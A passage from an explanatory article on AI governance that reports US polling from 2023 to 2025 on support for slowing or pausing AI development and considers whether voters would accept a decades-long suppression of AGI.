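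As of early December 2026, no state is known to have accepted such a maximum for itself or for companies on its territory. That may change. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift.

### Would voters support a slowdown?

American voters have favoured restraint in polls since at least 2023. That April, YouGov told people about the Future of Life Institute's letter and asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69% supported it. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules.

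The Future of Life Institute polled Americans specifically about superhuman AI in October 2025, and 64% said developers shouldn't build it until it's proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't build it at all. The institute campaigns for this position, but its result is consistent with Gallup's.

All three polls predate the incidents of summer 2026, which may have made people more worried. But the pollsters didn't ask whether people would accept a specific loss, such as having nothing better than today's chatbots for 20 years or letting a relative go without a treatment that AI might have discovered. A six-month pause would require a much smaller sacrifice. A government that wanted to suppress AGI for decades would have to keep winning elections after voters began to notice what they were missing.
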